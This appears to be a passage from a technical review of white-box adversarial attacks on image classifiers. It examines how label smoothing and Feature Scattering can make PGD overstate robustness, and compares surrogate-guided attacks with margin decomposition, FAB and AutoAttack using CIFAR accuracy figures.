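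The transfer result is the best argument for guidance, because the ordinary network's gradients led to errors that PGD on the target had missed. But two attacks that used only the target found at least as many errors. One was Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε, and the other used the starting method of Tashiro and colleagues.

Naseer and colleagues built a test case that gave a similar false impression. They combined one-step adversarial training with large random starts and label smoothing, which raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0 to about 75%. Smoothing alone had produced a similar rise for Fu and colleagues, so it may account for much of this one too. The amount of smoothing probably matters, though. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a network with label smoothing (β = 0.5) and no adversarial training, and its accuracy under PGD was only 10.86%.

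### Smaller gradients or misleading ones

One explanation is that smoothing shrinks the gradients. Naseer and colleagues analyse this effect in a proposition, but its signed inequality appears to fail for the correct class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit i shows the problem. It equals p_i − t_i, where t_i is the target probability. For three classes and β = 0.3, the smoothed targets are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

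| Output probabilities, correct class first | Derivatives with ordinary labels | Derivatives with smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.33, 0.24, 0.09 | −0.13, 0.14, −0.01 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −0.05, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.15, −0.06, −0.09 |

Smoothing lowers the derivatives for the wrong classes and raises the one for the correct class, so no inequality in a single direction holds for all three. The claim also fails for absolute values, because smoothing makes every derivative larger in size when the network is more confident than the smoothed labels, as in the second row.

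An attacker also normally uses the ordinary label, regardless of how the defender trained the network. At the ideal output for β = 0.9 and ten classes, the attack's gradient puts a weight of 0.81 on lowering the correct logit and 0.09 on raising each wrong one. These weights are far from zero, unlike those of the overconfident ballot networks, so the softmax does not make the adversarial examples hard to find.

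*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) had argued that smaller logit gradients bring real robustness. According to its linear approximation, a single signed step fools the network if

ε ≥ 1 / ‖∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_j‖_1

In a linear approximation written with logits, the required perturbation should be the gap z_y − z_j divided by the l_1 norm of the gradient difference. Smoothing shrinks both, so a smaller gradient difference does not necessarily require a larger perturbation. If the gap is 20 and the norm is 1,000, the attack needs ε = 0.02, and that stays the same if smoothing makes both 25 times smaller. Smaller gradients also leave a signed step unchanged unless they round to zero, so PGD must be failing because the gradients point in unhelpful directions.

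### When one logit dominates the attack

Ma and colleagues explain the unhelpful directions by splitting the margin loss into two parts. An attack can raise the margin z_w − z_y by raising the highest wrong logit, z_w, or lowering the correct one, z_y. If the two parts conflict and one has a much larger gradient, the larger gradient determines the direction of the step.

Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The margin, meaning the wrong logit minus the correct one, then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. If the correct logit soon levels off above the wrong one, the attack fails to cause a misclassification. Darkening the pixel might have worked, because the wrong logit could eventually have overtaken the correct one although both were rising.

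Ma and colleagues measure the conflict using only the coordinates where the two parts disagree. They sum the absolute margin gradient over the coordinates where the correct logit dominates and over those where the wrong logit dominates, then divide the larger sum by the smaller. A ratio near 1 means the two are balanced. In their experiments, label smoothing raised the ratio immediately, especially without adversarial training. The ratio does not measure robustness, because it can change during the attack.

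A simpler test is to run PGD on each part separately. On four defended networks with highly unbalanced gradients, raising the highest wrong logit alone fooled the network more often than raising the full margin. One of the four used Feature Scattering, which became the main example for the guided attack. This defence perturbs training images by moving their internal features apart, and it also smooths the labels.

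Feature Scattering passed all five checks for misleading gradients. PGD caused more errors than a single-step attack, attacks with an unlimited budget succeeded on every image, and neither random sampling nor a gradient-free attack did better than PGD. Perturbations transferred from an ordinary network raised the defended network's error rate only from 10.02% on clean images to 11.11%, whereas plain transfer had succeeded against the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues.

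### The two parts of the guided loss

The guided attack of Naseer and colleagues still uses the target's gradient but changes the loss to one they call "match and deceive", in which a second model's output influences which logits the attack pushes. The matching part pulls the target's output towards the second model's output and away from the target's own output on the clean image. The deceiving part multiplies the two models' logits class by class and applies cross-entropy to the products.

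Let z be the target's logits on the attacked image, s the second model's logits, and z_0 the target's logits on the clean image. If squared distance measures how close two outputs are, the attack raises

‖z − z_0‖_2² − ‖z − s‖_2²

The derivative of this expression with respect to z is 2(s − z_0), because the target's current output cancels. The matching part therefore pushes the target's output in the direction from its clean output to the second model's current prediction. Unlike the guidance in the attack of Sriramanan and colleagues, it gives a direction even at the clean image, unless the two models' outputs already agree.

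For the deceiving part, write u_j = z_j s_j for the product in class j, and let q_j be the probabilities that softmax assigns to these products. The loss is

L = −log q_y

Each update then has the following structure:

1. Run both models on the current image.
2. Compare the target's output with the second model's and with its own stored clean output.
3. Multiply the two sets of logits and compute cross-entropy on the products.
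4. Combine the two parts of the loss and backpropagate through both models to the image.
5. Take a projected gradient step, keeping the perturbation inside the ball and the pixels in their valid range.

The chain rule shows what the second model contributes to the deceiving part. Let t_j be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

∇_x L = Σ_j (q_j − t_j)(s_j ∇_x z_j + z_j ∇_x s_j)

The term with ∇_x z_j passes through the target and is weighted by the second model's logit s_j. The term with ∇_x s_j passes through the second model and has no direct effect on the target's prediction. It can still help indirectly by changing s_j, which changes the direction of later steps.

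Multiplication also keeps a model with large logits from dominating the sum. For non-zero logits,

∇_x u_j = u_j ( ∇_x z_j / z_j + ∇_x s_j / s_j )

so each model contributes its relative change. Making all of one model's logits ten times larger doesn't alter the balance between the two models, as it would if the attack averaged their logits. This suits a target with smoothed labels, whose logits may stay below 1 while an ordinary network's reach 15. The products still grow, however, and large products can bring back the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy.

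### A three-class example

Suppose class 1 is correct and the target's logits are (2, 1, −1) on both the clean image and the current perturbed image. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes these logits by −0.29, 0.26 and 0.04. The next table shows how the guided loss changes these pushes for different outputs of the second model. The matching column uses squared distance, as above.

| Second model's logits | Product of logits | Deceiving loss | Push from matching | Push from deceiving |
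|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −2 | 6, 1, 2 | 0.02 | 2, 0, −2 | −0.07, 0.01, −0.04 |
| 1, 3, −2 | 2, 3, 2 | 1.55 | −2, 4, −2 | −0.79, 1.73, −0.42 |
| −1, 3, 1 | −2, 3, −1 | 5.02 | −6, 4, 4 | 0.99, 2.93, 0.02 |

In the first row, the second model still confidently predicts the correct class, so matching its output pushes the target towards the correct answer. The guidance becomes useful in the second row, after the attack has fooled the second model into predicting class 2. Both parts now lower the target's correct logit and raise its logit for class 2. A second model that resists the attack could therefore hinder the attack on the target.

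In the third row, the second model's correct logit is negative, so lowering the product for class 1 requires raising the target's correct logit. The attack can still succeed because the deceiving part pushes class 2 up about three times as hard as class 1, and the matching part lowers class 1. This emphasis on a wrong logit may explain why guidance helps with unbalanced gradients, where raising a wrong logit works better than lowering the correct one.

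A different problem arises when both logits for a class are negative. In the first row, class 3 has a larger product than class 2, although both models rank class 3 last. To raise that product, the attack makes both logits more negative, which moves both models farther from predicting class 3.

In an extreme case, both models have the logits (1, 0, −3). The products are then (1, 0, 9) and the deceiving loss is 8.0, even though both models predict the correct class. Adding 3 to every logit changes neither model's probabilities, but the products become (16, 9, 0) and the loss falls to 0.0009. The deceiving part thus depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits.

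Negative pairs are probably common, since Fu and colleagues observed ranges that extend below zero for both ordinary and smoothed networks. The matching part does not multiply logits and may counteract some pushes in the wrong direction, but it does not consistently favor the easiest wrong class. The combined loss is best seen as a heuristic that has to be tested experimentally.

### Large gains where gradients mislead

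The attack was very effective against Feature Scattering. The table gives the robust accuracies from *Guidance Through Surrogate*. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss | Guided attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
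| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | | 52.0% | 51.9% |

The guided attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness on CIFAR-100, but on TRADES, 50 guided steps did only 0.1 points better than 100 steps with the margin loss. We would expect both results if guidance helps only when the target's own gradients mislead the attack.

The contrast also supports Naseer and colleagues' proposal to use the attack as a diagnostic tool. A large gap between the results of PGD and the guided attack proves that PGD overestimated the network's robustness, but a small gap is only weak evidence that PGD's estimate was accurate.

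### How much the second model contributes

The guided attack differs from PGD in both its loss and its use of a second model, so comparing the two attacks cannot separate the effects of these changes. Other results in *Guidance Through Surrogate* suggest that most of the gain is possible without a second model. On the CIFAR-100 network, an attack with a scale-free loss, which ignores the overall size of the logits, reached 3.0%. This was 39.0 points below PGD's result, or about 95% of the guided attack's 40.9-point reduction.

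On the CIFAR-10 network, the boundary attack FAB left 40.84% accuracy, practically the same as the guided attack's 40.9%. FAB is slower, but its result shows that the target's own gradients are enough to find that many errors.

Ma and colleagues' experiments on Feature Scattering allow a wider comparison. They used the released CIFAR-10 network, and their PGD result of 69.35% is close to the 68.6% that Naseer and colleagues report. None of the attacks in the next table uses a second model.

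| Attack | Accuracy of Feature Scattering |
|---|---|
| Repeated signed steps with momentum, 40 steps and 2 restarts* | 70.79% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 5 restarts | 69.35% |
| PGD, 400 steps and 100 restarts* | 64.10% |
| Auto-PGD with a scale-free loss | 51.82% |
| PGD with varied starting outputs | 44.89% |
| Margin decomposition | 42.16% |
| Auto-PGD with a scale-free loss and several target classes | 37.29% |
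| Margin decomposition with several target classes | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack | 36.65% |
| Ensemble with margin decomposition | 36.25% |

*On 1,000 test images instead of all 10,000.

PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps can make 40,000 updates per image, yet accuracy stayed at 64.10%. More computation could not replace a change in the direction of the steps. Adding momentum made the attack slightly weaker than plain PGD.

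Ma and colleagues designed the margin decomposition attack for this purpose. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the highest wrong logit or lowers the correct one, alternating between restarts. It spends the other 80 steps on the full margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and gradually falls to zero. The attack came within 1.3 points of the guided attack's result, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from changing the early direction.

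The versions with several target classes lowered accuracy further. The ensemble with margin decomposition left only 36.25% accuracy, so if both studies attacked the same released network, the guided attack missed adversarial examples on at least 4.6% of the test images. An evaluation with 50 guided steps can therefore still overestimate robustness. The comparison doesn't show that guidance is inefficient, because the ensemble used many more updates per image.

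Separate experiments confirm that changing the loss can be enough to improve an attack. Ma and colleagues ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the target's outputs, on 1,000 images. Its success rate against Feature Scattering rose from 28.2% with its usual loss to 45.6% with the two-stage loss. SPSA uses neither a second model nor exact gradients, so neither can explain the improvement.

They also added label smoothing with β = 0.5 to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. Margin decomposition therefore removed the whole apparent gain in robustness, nearly six points, without using a second model.

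The margin-loss results need some caution because they differ between studies. For Feature Scattering, Naseer and colleagues report 60.6%, while Ma and colleagues report 69.56% for 100 steps. For TRADES, the figures are 52.0% and 55.07%. Differences in step size, implementation or the trained networks could explain these gaps. The PGD results for Feature Scattering agree much better, so the nine-point difference there probably comes from the margin-loss attack itself. For TRADES, the comparison within *Guidance Through Surrogate* is more reliable than comparing its 51.9% with figures from other studies.

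### Choosing the second model

Plain transfer failed on Feature Scattering, so the guided attack cannot be succeeding only by copying perturbations that work on an ordinary network. It still uses the target's gradient, and the second model can change which of the target's logits receive the largest weights. A model could therefore help guide the attack even if its own perturbations transfer badly.

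The choice of second model still matters for the part of the gradient that passes through it. If the signs of this part often disagree with those of the target's gradient, it can cancel useful steps. Djilani and colleagues conclude from their transfer experiments that attackers need to adapt the second model carefully to each target. A robust second model has a disadvantage in a guided attack because it may keep predicting the correct class, as in the first row of the three-class example.

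Naseer and colleagues also ran their attack with other second models. These swaps can show how sensitive the attack is to the choice of model, but a control without an independent model would measure that model's contribution more directly. The control could use a copy of the target as the second model. The deceiving part would then apply cross-entropy to the squared logits, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. If this version worked equally well, the benefit would come from the unusual loss. A failure where an independent model succeeded would be much stronger evidence that guidance helps.

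### What a guided step costs

Counting only steps makes the guided attack look cheaper than it is. Each guided step needs a forward and a backward pass through both models, not just the target. If the second model needs r times as much computation as the target, T guided steps cost about

T(1 + r)

pairs of target passes. With two models of equal size, 50 guided steps therefore take about as long as 100 PGD steps. The guided attack still left Feature Scattering with 27.7 points less accuracy on CIFAR-10, so extra computation cannot account for its advantage over PGD. On TRADES, however, its apparent saving of half the steps would disappear.

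A smaller second model reduces the compute needed. With r = 0.2, for example, 50 guided steps take as much compute as 60 ordinary ones. Both models also have to fit in memory, and someone has to train the second model if no suitable one is available.

Guidance looks better when compared with FAB, which needs more work per step. In tests by Sriramanan and colleagues, FAB took about six times as long as their guided margin attack for the same number of iterations. If that ratio held for Feature Scattering, 100 iterations of FAB would take about as long as 600 PGD steps. Fifty guided steps with an equally large second model would reach almost the same accuracy in about a sixth of the time. The actual saving depends on the implementation, the number of restarts and how soon each attack stops on images it has broken.

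The guided margin attack of Sriramanan and colleagues weakens this argument for a second model. In single runs of 100 steps on ten defended CIFAR-10 networks, it left accuracy 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than FAB did. It also ran faster and used only the target model. The ten networks did not include Feature Scattering, whose gradients are unusually misleading, so the result may not hold for that defense.

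### Guidance inside AutoAttack

Naseer and colleagues also combined their guidance with AutoAttack and report that this made AutoAttack more efficient and faster to converge. The gain in efficiency is plausible because an evaluator needs to run later attacks only on the images that survived the earlier ones. On the CIFAR-10 version of Feature Scattering, 68.6% of images survived PGD and 40.9% survived the guided attack, so starting with the guided attack instead of PGD would leave about 40% fewer images for the slower attacks.

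A faster start may not lower the final accuracy, because AutoAttack already breaks many images that the guided attack misses, and its other parts may eventually find the same errors as a guided version. On TRADES, where guidance barely improved on the margin loss, guidance would leave about as many images for the later attacks as the margin loss does. Guidance could therefore save the most time on networks with misleading gradients.

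*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) says that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model takes to train, which can make the attack impractical. The paper also lists improvements to white-box attacks, none of which requires a second model. One replaces the usual gradient update with the conjugate gradient method, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions.

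Few white-box attacks from 2023 to 2026 appear to add another model's gradient, and independent replications of the guided attack also appear to be rare. One likely reason is that attacks that use only the target model can correct many of the same misleading directions without having to choose and run a second one.
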